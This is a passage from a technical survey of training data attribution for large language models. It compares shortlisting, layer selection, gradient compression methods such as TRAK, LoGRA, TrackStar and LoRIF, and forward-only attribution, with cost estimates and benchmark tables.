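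Shortlists can also help before any user asks a question. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) needed influence rankings for 5,000 generated images to train a faster method. Their slow method took two hours per image to search 100,000 training images, so they ranked only each image's 10,000 nearest neighbors. They also sampled images from outside the shortlist and gave them the worst possible rank. This would teach the faster method to ignore any influential image the shortlist had missed.

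### Filtering by words and sharing gradients

Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25 to choose 10,000 candidate passages per query for their language models. A passage's score is the sum of the weights of the query tokens it contains, and rarer tokens have larger weights. In a collection of a million passages, a token found in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and one found in half of them has a weight of 0.7.

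In our 7-billion-parameter example, computing the gradients of 10,000 candidates would take 17.5 minutes on one accelerator. If the user can wait only ten seconds, one accelerator can process about 95 candidates, and eight can process about 760.

Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter "significantly biases the results." If two queries have different influential passages, the model may have learned the two answers from different data, or the queries may only use different words. The filter also excludes passages that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it, and these were some of the cases that most interested the researchers.

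Their alternative was to search a large unfiltered sample and compare each training gradient with many queries at once. Memory limits the number of queries, because each query's gradient, after multiplication by the inverse Hessian, is as large as the part of the model it covers. Only a handful fit at full size.

They solved this by compressing the query gradients. A layer's gradient is a matrix, and before the inverse Hessian is applied it is a sum of one simple product per token. A short query therefore has a gradient of low rank, which means that two thin matrices multiplied together can reproduce it. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian spoils this exact structure, but Grosse and colleagues found that a rank of 32 still gave almost the same influence scores on their 52-billion-parameter model. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the two thin matrices contain

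$$32\times(4{,}096+16{,}384)=655{,}360$$

numbers, about 100 times fewer than the full gradient. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory together. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* is a later study of pretraining data whose authors also hold many query gradients in memory.

Batching suits an audit because many queries can share the 29-hour pass, and the search isn't biased towards training examples that share words with the query. But batching doesn't shorten the wait for a single user.

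A shortlist is more useful for that user but loses its advantage as the number of queries grows, because each query has its own candidates. If 100 queries have shortlists of 10,000 examples with none in common, the computer has to calculate a million gradients, as many as in the full pass. With more queries than that, searching everything takes less work, unless the shortlists overlap.

### Using only some of the parameters

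With a curvature approximation that treats layers separately, such as EK-FAC, an influence score is a sum of one term per layer. Restricting the calculation to certain layers drops the other terms. The gradients then have fewer entries and the inverse Hessian is easier to handle, but this saves less time than one might expect.

Our example uses six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model forward, two to carry derivatives back through the layers, and two to turn those derivatives into gradients for the weights. If we need only the last layer's gradient, we can skip nearly all the backward work, and the 29-hour pass takes about 10 hours. If we need only the first layer's gradient, the pass takes about 19 hours, because we still have to carry derivatives back through the whole model.

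The last layer was therefore a popular choice, but Yeh and colleagues found that it gives misleading rankings for language classifiers. By the last layer, the model has reduced different texts to similar features, so many unrelated examples have similar gradients. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. Large positive and negative scores then largely cancel across the training set. This cancellation effect, as Yeh and colleagues call it, makes it hard to tell which examples mattered.

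To fix this, they applied TracIn to the word embeddings, the first layer of weights, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Training on a text changes only the embeddings of its own tokens, so two texts can be compared using only the tokens they share. The comparison still reflects context, because the gradients pass back through all the later layers. For example, "not" contributed 0.34 to the score for two sentence pairs that both used it to negate something, but −0.05 when one of the pairs used it in "not only".

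Yeh and colleagues tested the methods by deleting the 10 to 100 examples ranked most helpful for a query and retraining the model ten times for each number deleted. On toxic comments, deleting the examples chosen using the word embeddings lowered the model's score for the correct class by an average of 0.100. The drop was 0.013 with TracIn on the last layer and 0.008 with an influence function on the last layer. On news articles, the drops were 0.166, 0.021 and 0.018, in the same order.

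These are large differences, but Yeh and colleagues tested only classifiers, and they caution that the last layer may behave differently in models that generate text. A method based on shared tokens could also miss influence between texts with different words. With the embeddings held fixed during training, it still beat the last-layer methods when the researchers searched only the 5,000 comments with the least word overlap, thanks to common tokens such as the markers at the start and end of every text. When they trained the embeddings too, deleting the low-overlap examples chosen by any of the methods did not change the prediction.

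### Newer tests of layer choice

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the advice to use the first layer. They added wrong labels to eight language data sets, fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of training examples that ranked worst, and fine-tuned again. The final model's accuracy had little or no correlation with how much a layer's gradients cancelled. On the 7-billion-parameter model, early and middle attention layers usually worked best, beating the worst choice, generally the final classification layer, by 10 to 15%. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

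The last layer's poor results also depended partly on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. They normally averaged each training example's scores over many validation examples. When they instead used each validation example's scores as votes against the lowest-ranked training examples, TracIn on the classification layer rose from 12th place to joint first on the 7-billion-parameter model. Voting across queries can't help explain a single prediction, because there is only one query.

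The most worrying result for explanations is that scores from early, middle and late layers were only weakly correlated, so the choice of layer can change which training examples a user sees. We can't tell which layer's list is right for a single prediction from how well the scores find wrong labels across a data set.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested individual components of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They paraphrased 988 fine-tuning examples and checked whether gradient similarity could identify each original among five candidates with similar wording. The full gradient identified the original 99.3% of the time. In a harder version, the model wrote its own answer to each paraphrased prompt, and the full gradient's accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the chance level of 20%. A small set of components, chosen one at a time to raise accuracy,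 reached about 36%.

So extra parameters can add noise as well as information. But Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the components for their accuracy on this task, which probably overstates the result, and they left out the inverse Hessian. The original example also may not be the one that most influenced the model's new answer. The attention layers' value weights did worst in the harder version, whereas Vitel and Chhabra found that adapters on those weights were best at finding wrong labels. I don't expect one set of layers to be best for every purpose.

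Low-rank fine-tuning avoids this problem if we only want to measure the influence of the fine-tuning data. It trains small additions to the model, called adapters, and keeps the original weights fixed. The fine-tuning examples can affect the model only through the adapter, so ignoring the fixed weights loses nothing. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses this approach on a one-billion-parameter model, where the adapter has about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.12% of the total.

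With the same proportion in our 7-billion-parameter example, each gradient would shrink from 14 gigabytes to 17 megabytes. Computing a million of them would still take about 19 hours, because the derivatives have to pass back through the whole model. But they would fit in 17 terabytes, which the computer could read from disk in 28 minutes.

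## Can gradients be computed once, compressed and reused for every prediction?

Storing the training gradients for reuse saves time only if they are much smaller than full gradients. In our 7-billion-parameter example, the computer could read a million stored gradients in one second if each had about 5,000 numbers instead of 7 billion.

A gradient index is a stored set of gradients compressed in this way. Building one takes a full pass over the training set, or 29 hours in our example. Let $P$ be the matrix that turns a gradient with $p$ entries into a vector with $k$ entries. The index holds $Pg_i$ for every training example, plus the inverse of a $k\times k$ curvature matrix. Each new query then needs one gradient, compressed with the same $P$, and one inner product per training example:

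$$\Delta_i(q)\approx\frac1n\,(Pg_q)^\top(PHP^\top)^{-1}(Pg_i)$$

With $k=5{,}000$, a million inner products take about $10^{10}$ operations, which is very little work for an accelerator, and computing the query's gradient takes about a tenth of a second. Reading the index takes most of the time. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out that this method turns influence functions into a search for similar vectors, for which fast software already exists. But any further training makes the index out of date.

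### Why random projection roughly preserves inner products

The matrix $P$ can be random. For example, the gradients $(3,4)$ and $(2,1)$ have an inner product of 10. We can compress each gradient to a single number by multiplying its entries by random signs, using the same signs for both gradients, and adding up the results. With the signs $(+,+)$, the gradients become 7 and 3, and their product is 21. With $(+,-)$, they become −1 and 1, and their product is −1. The other two choices of sign give the same two products. The average over all four choices is exactly 10, although each product is far from it.

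A projection to $k$ numbers averages over $k$ such random draws, so the errors partly cancel. If the entries of $P$ come independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/k$, the error in the inner product of two gradients $a$ and $b$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|a\|^2\|b\|^2+(a\cdot b)^2}{k}}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a gradient with 7 billion entries can be compressed to the same number of values as one with 7 million, with the same accuracy. Park and colleagues rely on a general result of this kind, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984.

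The error matters more when the search is large. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1 and $k=4{,}096$, the error has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Among a million unrelated training examples, the largest chance error will be nearly five times that, or about 0.08. A related example needs a similarity well above 0.08 to stand out. Halving the error takes four times the storage.

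The lemma also covers only plain inner products. An influence score includes the inverse Hessian, and $(PHP^\top)^{-1}$ measures curvature only within the $k$ combinations of parameters that $P$ keeps. Choe and colleagues offer a partial justification based on damping. The Gauss-Newton curvature in a direction is roughly the average squared size of the training gradients along it, so a typical gradient is small along a flat direction. This offsets the large weight that the inverse Hessian gives to such directions. With damping $\lambda$, a direction with curvature $\lambda_k$ then contributes in proportion to

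$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\lambda}$$

A direction whose curvature is nine times the damping keeps 90% of its contribution, and one whose curvature is a ninth of the damping keeps 10%. Discarding the flattest directions should therefore lose little.

This supports keeping the steep directions more than it supports a random projection, which mixes all of them. Choe and colleagues found that a projection built from the steepest K-FAC directions beat a random one on two image benchmarks but did worse on a small language model, so they used random projections for their large language models.

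### TRAK

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, uses random projection to treat a neural network as logistic regression. It has five steps:

1. Approximate the model's output by a straight line around the trained parameters. The output is $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The loss $-\log p$ equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, so the approximate model is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of $f$.
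2. Compress those gradients with a random projection.
3. Score the training examples with a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Repeat with several models trained on random subsets of the data, and average.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, so that small scores become exactly zero.

Writing $\phi$ for a compressed gradient and $\Phi$ for the matrix with one training example's $\phi_i$ in each row, the score in the third step is

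$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The original formula also has a leverage correction and a weight of $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the curvature matrix. Park and colleagues dropped both because neither made much difference in tests.

Averaging over several models reduces the effect of chance in training. On CIFAR-10 and the language task QNLI, TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. But each extra model needs its own training run and index, and each query needs a gradient from every model.

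For large language models, the projection itself takes a lot of memory and computation. Compressing 8 billion parameters to about 4,000 numbers requires a 128-terabyte random matrix. A program can generate the random numbers as needed instead of storing them, but it still has to do the multiplications. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with over a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte accelerator.

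TRAK also became much less accurate in a larger search. Chang and colleagues used it to look for sentences that state a given fact. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if such a sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per query, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates. Chang and colleagues mainly blame TRAK's output function and its failure to adjust for the length of each gradient, not the random projection.

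### Compressing each side of a layer

LoGRA, the method of Choe and colleagues, avoids the huge projection matrix by using the structure of a layer's gradient. As in K-FAC, this gradient is a sum of products $d_ta_t^\top$, one per token, where $a_t$ is the layer's input and $d_t$ is the gradient with respect to its output. LoGRA applies one small random matrix to the outputs and another to the inputs:

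$$P_o\left(\sum_t d_ta_t^\top\right)P_i^\top=\sum_t(P_od_t)(P_ia_t)^\top$$

The right-hand side needs only the shortened vectors, so the computer never has to form the full gradient. For the layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs from our earlier example, reducing the inputs to 96 numbers and the outputs to 384 gives a compressed gradient with 36,864 entries. An ordinary random projection to the same size would need a matrix with 87 billion entries, while LoGRA's two matrices have 1.25 million in total.

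Choe and colleagues used their method, LoGRA, to build a 3.5-terabyte index of compressed gradients for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a billion tokens of web text. At the speed they report, this takes about 59 hours on one A100 accelerator. With the index, they scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, which has to recompute the training gradients. On three smaller benchmarks, LoGRA was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but clearly better than the other methods they tested.

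The throughput figure depends on comparing 256 queries at once. With only four at once, LoGRA scored about 1,600 pairs per second. At these rates, and with a training set of about 1.95 million sequences (inferred from the reported figures), 256 queries would take about 105 minutes and four would take about 81. The larger batch averages 25 seconds per query, but someone with a single question would probably wait more than an hour.

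The saving in money is much clearer. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 accelerator-hours for 256 queries, or about $45,000 at their quoted price of $4 an hour. Storing the 3.5-terabyte index costs about $2.50 a day.

### Normalizing the stored gradients

TrackStar is the method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. It uses the same two-sided projection but adjusts the gradients before comparing them. Each example's compressed vector is

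$$R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{g}{\sqrt V}$$

rescaled to length 1. The influence score is the inner product of two such vectors.

$V$ is the average squared gradient for each parameter, which the training software already tracks. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ separately for each parameter stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score. $R$ is a curvature matrix that mixes statistics from the training examples and the queries. Including the queries gives less weight to whatever they all share, such as the words "is located in the following country" in a set of geography questions.

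Rescaling to length 1 made the largest difference. When Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million training passages, TrackStar's top results raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points in the tail-patch test. The rise was 1.95 points without the matrix $R$, and 0.04 points without both $R$ and the rescaling. Long, irrelevant passages often have large gradients, and without rescaling they filled the top of the list.

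With these changes, the score no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. An example with a large gradient may have a large leave-one-out effect on many predictions, but rescaling is designed to rank it lower. The new ranking may still explain a single prediction better. The mixed matrix also works best when it can be learned from a set of similar queries, which a user who asks an unusual question won't have.

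TrackStar stores 65,536 numbers per passage, for a total of 87 terabytes. Reading all of it at 10 gigabytes per second would take about two and a half hours. Even 65,536 numbers per passage may be too few. Accuracy had begun to level off at that size for models with 154 million and one billion parameters, but it was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model.

GraSS, a method from 2025, reduces the work of building an index instead. According to *LoRIF*, the version of GraSS for ordinary layers keeps only some entries of the inputs and output gradients, multiplies them to form a smaller gradient, and compresses that with a random matrix made up mostly of zeros. GraSS still stores a full vector for every training example, so its index takes as long to read as another with the same number of entries.

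### How LoRIF shrinks the index

LoRIF compresses the gradients a second time, after a two-sided projection like LoGRA's. For our layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, suppose the projection leaves a matrix with 768 rows and 192 columns, or 147,456 entries. LoRIF approximates this matrix as

$$\tilde G_i\approx u_iv_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ has 768 rows, $v_i$ has 192 rows, and both have $c$ columns. With $c=1$, they contain 960 numbers in total, about 154 times fewer than the matrix. To find them, LoRIF starts with a guess for $v_i$, multiplies it by $\tilde G_i$ to get $u_i$, multiplies that by the transpose of $\tilde G_i$ to get a better $v_i$, and repeats this eight times.

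On GPT2-small and a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank-1 version keeps only 30% to 39% of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. LoRIF discards this much because doing so frees up space for a larger projection. In its tests, quadrupling the size of the projected gradient improved accuracy more than quadrupling $c$, even though it only doubled the storage.

A larger projection creates a second problem. The curvature matrix for 147,456 entries would take up 87 gigabytes for this one layer, and inverting it would need more. LoRIF therefore finds only the $r$ steepest directions. It puts the projected training gradients in the rows of a matrix $G$ and approximates it by a truncated singular value decomposition, $G\approx U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns $v_k$ of $V$ are the steepest directions, and the squares of the singular values $\sigma_k$ in $\Sigma$ give the curvature along them. The approximate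 curvature matrix is

$$V\Sigma^2V^\top+\lambda I$$

Its curvature is $\sigma_k^2+\lambda$ along each of the $r$ directions and just $\lambda$ along all the others. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a matrix of this kind, gives

$$\frac1\lambda I-\frac1{\lambda^2}V\left(\Sigma^{-2}+\frac1\lambda I\right)^{-1}V^\top$$

The matrix in parentheses is diagonal, so inverting it is easy. Multiplying by the two gradients gives the score, up to a constant:

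$$\frac1\lambda\left[g_q\cdot g_i-\sum_{k=1}^r\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2+\lambda}(v_k\cdot g_q)(v_k\cdot g_i)\right]$$

The score starts from the plain inner product and subtracts most of the part that comes from steep directions. Suppose $\lambda=1$, the only steep direction is the first coordinate, with $\sigma^2=9$, and the gradients are $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$. The plain inner product is 7. The first coordinate contributes 6, and the formula removes nine tenths of that contribution, so the score is 1.6. Dividing each product by its curvature gives the same answer, $6/10+1/1$. Arnoldi iteration also finds the steepest directions but discards the rest, while LoRIF keeps the flat directions and treats them all as having the same curvature.

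With $c=1$, the plain inner product is also quick to compute, because for each layer it equals $(u_q\cdot u_i)(v_q\cdot v_i)$, which uses the stored numbers directly.

### Accuracy against storage and time

*LoRIF* compares these methods on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters trained on 232,585 passages. The table gives the time each method takes to score all the passages for 487 queries on one H200 accelerator.

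| Method | Stored data | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoRIF, large index | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.343 |
| LoGRA, large index | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.312 |
| TrackStar, large index | 575 GiB | 241 seconds | 0.262 |
| Gradient inner product | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.058 |
| LoGRA, medium index | 144 GiB | 56.3 seconds | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, medium index | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 seconds | 0.207 |
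| LoRIF, small index | 4.1 GiB | 2.93 seconds | 0.139 |
| LoGRA, small index | 36 GiB | 16.4 seconds | 0.137 |
| Representation similarity | 0.33 GiB | 0.15 seconds | 0.010 |

EK-FAC stores only its curvature statistics and recomputes the training gradients. Its score is a better comparison here than a perfect score of 1, which no method can reach because training varies by chance.

At both the medium and small sizes, LoRIF is about as accurate as LoGRA and uses roughly a ninth of the storage. But the fast settings are much less accurate than EK-FAC, with about half its LDS at 25.5 seconds and about a third at 2.93 seconds.

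Most of this loss seems to come from saving space. When LoRIF kept the larger projection and skipped the rank-$c$ step, it reached an LDS of 0.388, almost as high as EK-FAC's, but the index took up 2,298 GiB and the queries took 26 minutes. The curvature correction also matters a great deal. The plain gradient inner product, which omits it, read as much data as LoGRA but had an LDS of only 0.058.

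*LoRIF* also compares its results with GraSS at equal storage. At 16.6 GiB, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.207 and GraSS had about 0.097. At 4.1 GiB, LoRIF had 0.139 and GraSS had about 0.055. The GraSS scores come from the LoRIF team's own implementation. Combining the methods, by selecting entries as GraSS does, made LoRIF's compression step 1.39 times faster at the medium size, with almost no change in accuracy if the selection was learned. At the small size, combining them lowered the LDS.

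### How long would one query take?

LoGRA spends about 96% of its 211 seconds loading the 575 GiB index, so even a single query would take more than three minutes. *LoRIF* reports the same time for 1,000 queries as for 487.

For LoRIF, loading takes a smaller share of the time. At LoGRA's loading rate of about 2.8 GiB per second, the medium index would take about six seconds to load and the small one about one and a half. Much of the remaining time is spent rebuilding each training gradient from $u_i$ and $v_i$ and projecting it onto the $r$ steep directions. That work doesn't depend on the number of queries either, so running only one query would again save little time.

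A program designed for single queries could avoid most of that work. It could multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix once, arrange the result for each layer as a matrix $S$, and score each training example with $u_i^\top Sv_i$, which is algebraically equivalent. For the medium index, this takes about 2.5 trillion operations over the whole training set, or less than a hundredth of a second at the speed in our 7-billion-parameter example. Real programs rarely reach that speed, but the calculation should still take well under a second. This estimate is based on the number of operations rather than a measured time.

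Loading would then take nearly all the time, unless the index stayed in the accelerator's memory between queries. An H200 has 141 GiB of memory, which easily holds LoRIF's small or medium index, even with the roughly 40 GiB that the medium version needs for its steep directions. LoGRA's small index also fits, but its medium one is slightly too large. The best LDS in the table for an index that fits in one H200's memory is therefore 0.207. LoRIF's large index would raise this to 0.343, but it would need about five H200s, or six to leave some room for the calculation.

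Memory becomes a harder limit as the training set grows. Chang and colleagues searched 365 million passages. One H200 GPU, with 141 GiB of memory, could hold about 200 two-byte numbers for each passage. Holding their whole 87-terabyte index in memory would take about 600 H200s.

### Results for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters

*LoRIF* also reports results for two larger models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. The indexes cover their fine-tuning data (2.2 million and 3.8 million examples, respectively) but not their pretraining data. Computing the LDS would require retraining these models many times, which is impractical, so the table gives tail-patch scores instead.

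| Model | Method | Stored data | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Representation similarity | 17 GiB | 7.3 seconds | 0.144% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient inner product | 1,639 GiB | 781 seconds | 0.411% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.546% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, smaller index | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.495% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger index | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.986% |
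| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds | 0.177% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, smaller index | 334 GiB | 223 seconds | 0.262% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger index | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds | 0.391% |

The smaller OLMo index is probably the most encouraging result for a single user. It covers 2.2 million examples for a 7-billion-parameter model and fits on one H200. Its tail-patch score is close to that of LoGRA's 1,639 GiB index, but only half that of the larger LoRIF index. A similar index for our million training examples would take up about 37 GiB. Scores for the two models are not comparable, because the extra training step used different learning rates and numbers of examples.

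The LoRIF paper also reports how a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the relevance of the top training example for 1,000 queries per model. With the larger OLMo index, it rated 17.8% of LoRIF's top examples completely irrelevant, compared with 31.7% of LoGRA's. An example can be influential without looking relevant, so this rating doesn't show that a result was wrong, but many users would find such results unhelpful.

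### Checking LoRIF by retraining

The LoRIF team also ran a direct leave-one-out test. They trained GPT2-small on 1,024 passages, chose 50 of them at random, and retrained the model without each one in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total, and averaged the results to reduce chance variation. Across 487 queries, the mean rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

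This is good evidence that the stored gradients contain information about leave-one-out effects. But the test used LoRIF's most accurate setting, with a large projection and $c=32$. On the full training set, that setting took 287 seconds, longer than LoGRA, so the correlation of 0.397 can't be paired with the 2.93-second or 25.5-second timings. The test also removed passages chosen at random, while a person who wants an explanation will see only the top-ranked ones.

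In a further experiment, the team removed the top-ranked passages for ten queries from the full training set. Removing the quarter of the data that LoRIF ranked highest worsened the model's predictions slightly more than removing LoGRA's top quarter, but there was no clear difference between the methods when the team removed only the top 128 passages. The smaller removal is closer to how people would use an explanation, so LoRIF's higher accuracy may matter less to them than its smaller index.

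### The cost of building an index

Building the OLMo index took about 68 hours with LoGRA and 68 to 72 hours with LoRIF on one H200. The index covers 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens, so this is about 31 hours per million, close to the 29 hours in our example. The Apertus index took 180 hours with LoGRA and 186 to 200 hours with LoRIF on two H200s. Nearly all of this time was spent computing the gradients, which both methods require.

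LoRIF takes longer to prepare, so it saves time overall only if there are enough queries. For the larger OLMo index, it makes up the four extra hours after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries. For the larger Apertus index, that takes 295 batches. A developer investigating a handful of mistakes would never run that many queries, but might still prefer LoRIF because each answer arrives sooner.

Better software can shorten the gradient pass. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a library, released in September 2026, that chooses between two exact ways of handling each layer's gradient. It can form the full gradient matrix, or keep the vectors $a_t$ and $d_t$ for each token and compute the inner product of two gradients directly from them:

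$$\sum_t\sum_s(a_t\cdot a'_s)(d_t\cdot d'_s)$$

Here the primes mark the second example. Storing the vectors takes less space than storing the matrix when the passage is short and the layer is wide. For our 768 × 3,072 layer, this holds for passages of up to 614 tokens. But the double sum compares every pair of tokens, so the number of operations grows with the square of the passage length. The library estimates the number of operations for each method and uses the one with fewer.

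In its developers' tests, dattri-LLM averaged 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library. It ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200s. The tests scored only 512 training passages, against one query for most models and four for the largest, so they measure how fast the software processes training gradients, not how long a user would wait for an answer from a large index. At 110 billion parameters, it processed 5.6 passages per second with EK-FAC. At that rate, a million passages would take about 50 hours.

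Liu and colleagues compared dattri-LLM with competitors including Bergson, another open-source library from 2026. They say Bergson can store full or compressed gradients and connect to widely used training software. dattri-LLM was 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson for gradient inner products. Its advantage was much larger for K-FAC and EK-FAC, partly because Bergson used full-size curvature matrices there while dattri-LLM used compressed ones.

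Another way to save time is to collect the gradients during training, which has to compute them anyway. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) does this for low-rank fine-tuning, compressing each example's gradient and gathering K-FAC statistics in the same pass. On a one-billion-parameter model, this made training 2.6% slower, compared with 10.7% for the best setting of LogIX, the software that Choe and colleagues released with LoGRA. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the slowdowns were 11.3% and 27.0%.

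If these percentages held for our example, saving the gradients during training would add a little to the training time and avoid a separate pass of 29 hours. However, this has to be planned before training starts, so it can't help with a model that already exists. The saved gradients also come from different points in training, whereas an influence function uses the final parameters.

The evidence for Traceprop's accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for its speed. Its LDS was almost the same as LogIX's, 0.641 against 0.639, but only on a very small model. On a 160-million-parameter model, Nautival's results were too noisy to distinguish any of the methods from one another. In tests on planted backdoors and wrong labels, gradient attribution did no better than ranking examples by the size of their gradients or by representation similarity.

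## Can an explanation be given without computing a gradient for the new prediction?

A gradient index still needs one new gradient for every query. In our 7-billion-parameter example, this takes about a tenth of a second, so skipping it would barely shorten the wait. But most methods that skip it also avoid computing gradients for the training examples or store far fewer numbers per example, which saves a lot of computation or storage. However, many of these methods no longer estimate the effect of removing a training example.

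### Forward-only attribution

The method of Ma and Nyarko still estimates that effect. An influence function uses the query's gradient only to work out how the query's loss changes when the parameters move in a given direction. If we already know how the parameters would move, we can move them that way, run the model on the query and measure the new loss. This takes only a forward pass, which runs the model without computing gradients.

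The preparation for training example $i$ starts from the trained parameters $\theta$ and runs gradient descent twice. One run raises the example's weight in the average loss from $1/n$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/n$, and the other lowers it to $(1-\varepsilon)/n$. The program stores how far the parameters moved in each run, $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$. For each query, it then needs one forward pass with each shift:

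$$\Delta_i(q)\approx\frac{L(q;\theta+\delta^-)-L(q;\theta+\delta^+)}{2\varepsilon}$$

The training set in the earlier example is 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a mean of 4. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, raising the weight of the 10 by $\varepsilon$ moves the fit to about 4.15, and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ moves the fit to about 3.85. The losses for the query at 1 are then about 4.95 and 4.05. Subtracting the first loss from the second and dividing by 0.2 gives −4.5, the same as the influence estimate.

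To see why the two agree, write $H_\lambda$ for the Hessian with damping $\lambda$ and $\eta$ for the step size. Close to $\theta$, each step of the first run changes the shift to

$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_\lambda)\,\delta_t-\frac{\eta\varepsilon}{n}\,g_i$$

The extra weight on example $i$ pushes the parameters by the same amount at every step, while the curvature of the training loss pulls them back. The steps add up to a geometric series, as in LiSSA:

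$$\delta_t=-\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\left[I-(I-\eta H_\lambda)^t\right]H_\lambda^{-1}g_i$$

If the step size is small enough and the damping makes every curvature positive, the power shrinks to zero, leaving the shift that a damped influence function predicts. The second run gives nearly the opposite shift, so the difference between the two losses cancels most of the error from the curvature of the query's loss. Storing only $\delta^+$ and using $-\delta^+$ in place of the other shift halves the preparation and storage but increases the error.

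As with LiSSA, the flat directions converge last. With a step size of 0.03, 200 steps cover 99.8% of the movement along a direction where the damped curvature is 1, but only about 6% along a direction where it is 0.01. Ma and Nyarko describe the simulation as "a few" gradient updates, but their accuracy scores kept rising until about 200 steps.

On MNIST digits, with a network of only 110,000 parameters, the method had an LDS of about 0.49 and a correlation of 0.022 with actual leave-one-out effects. Both figures matched or beat those of the other methods compared, but a correlation of 0.022 is close to zero. Chance variation in training may partly explain the low correlation.

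### Is forward-only attribution fast enough?

Ma and Nyarko calculate how much computation a query takes but don't time one. In our 7-billion-parameter example, a forward pass over a 1,000-token query takes about 0.035 seconds. Two passes for each of a million training examples would take 19 hours on one accelerator, only a third less than recomputing all the training gradients. Storage is a bigger obstacle. Each shift is as large as the model, so storing two per example takes 28 gigabytes, or 28 petabytes for the whole training set. Reading all of that from disk would take about a month.

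The preparation would be slow too. Ma and Nyarko count one gradient computation per simulated step. At that rate, two runs of 200 steps take about 42 seconds per training example, or 16 months for a million examples. This may be an underestimate, because each step follows the average gradient of the whole training set, and estimating that average from one example per step would make the shifts very noisy.

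The method makes more sense when there are a few large sources of data and many queries, as in the payments to publishers that Ma and Nyarko consider. With ten publishers, the shifts would occupy 280 gigabytes, and the 20 forward passes would take about 0.7 seconds per query. The company would learn which publisher mattered, but not which article.

Even then, using the stored shifts may take less arithmetic with a gradient than with forward passes. One could compute the query's gradient once and take its inner product with each shift. Computing the gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, however many sources there are, while the forward-only method needs two passes per source. The forward-only method therefore saves arithmetic only when there is a single source. With more sources, its advantages are practical, such as using less memory and running on systems built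 only to answer users.

Rounding could also cause trouble in a large model. Numbers stored in two bytes have about three significant digits, so adding a very small shift to a parameter may leave it unchanged. A larger $\varepsilon$ avoids this but makes the straight-line approximation worse. An experiment on a 110,000-parameter network gives little idea of how serious the problem would be with billions of parameters.

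### Comparing representations

Representation similarity uses the model's internal representations to compute the final score, not just to make a shortlist as FASTIF did. The score measures how close a training example's representation is to the query's, usually with an inner product. The model already computes the query's representation to produce its answer, so the only extra work is the comparison.

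If each representation in our example has 4,096 numbers, the index for a million training examples is about 8 gigabytes, and the computer can read it in under a second. Building it requires only forward passes, which take about ten hours instead of 29.

This is fast enough, but the scores are often poor. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, compared several methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on random subsets of four data sets and computed the LDS. The table includes two of the data sets, FLAN (a mixture of 66 language tasks) and SafeRLHF (responses labeled safe or unsafe).

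| Method | Numbers stored per example | LDS on FLAN | LDS on SafeRLHF | Average LDS, four data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer representations | 896 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.039 |
| General text embeddings | 384 | 0.009 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
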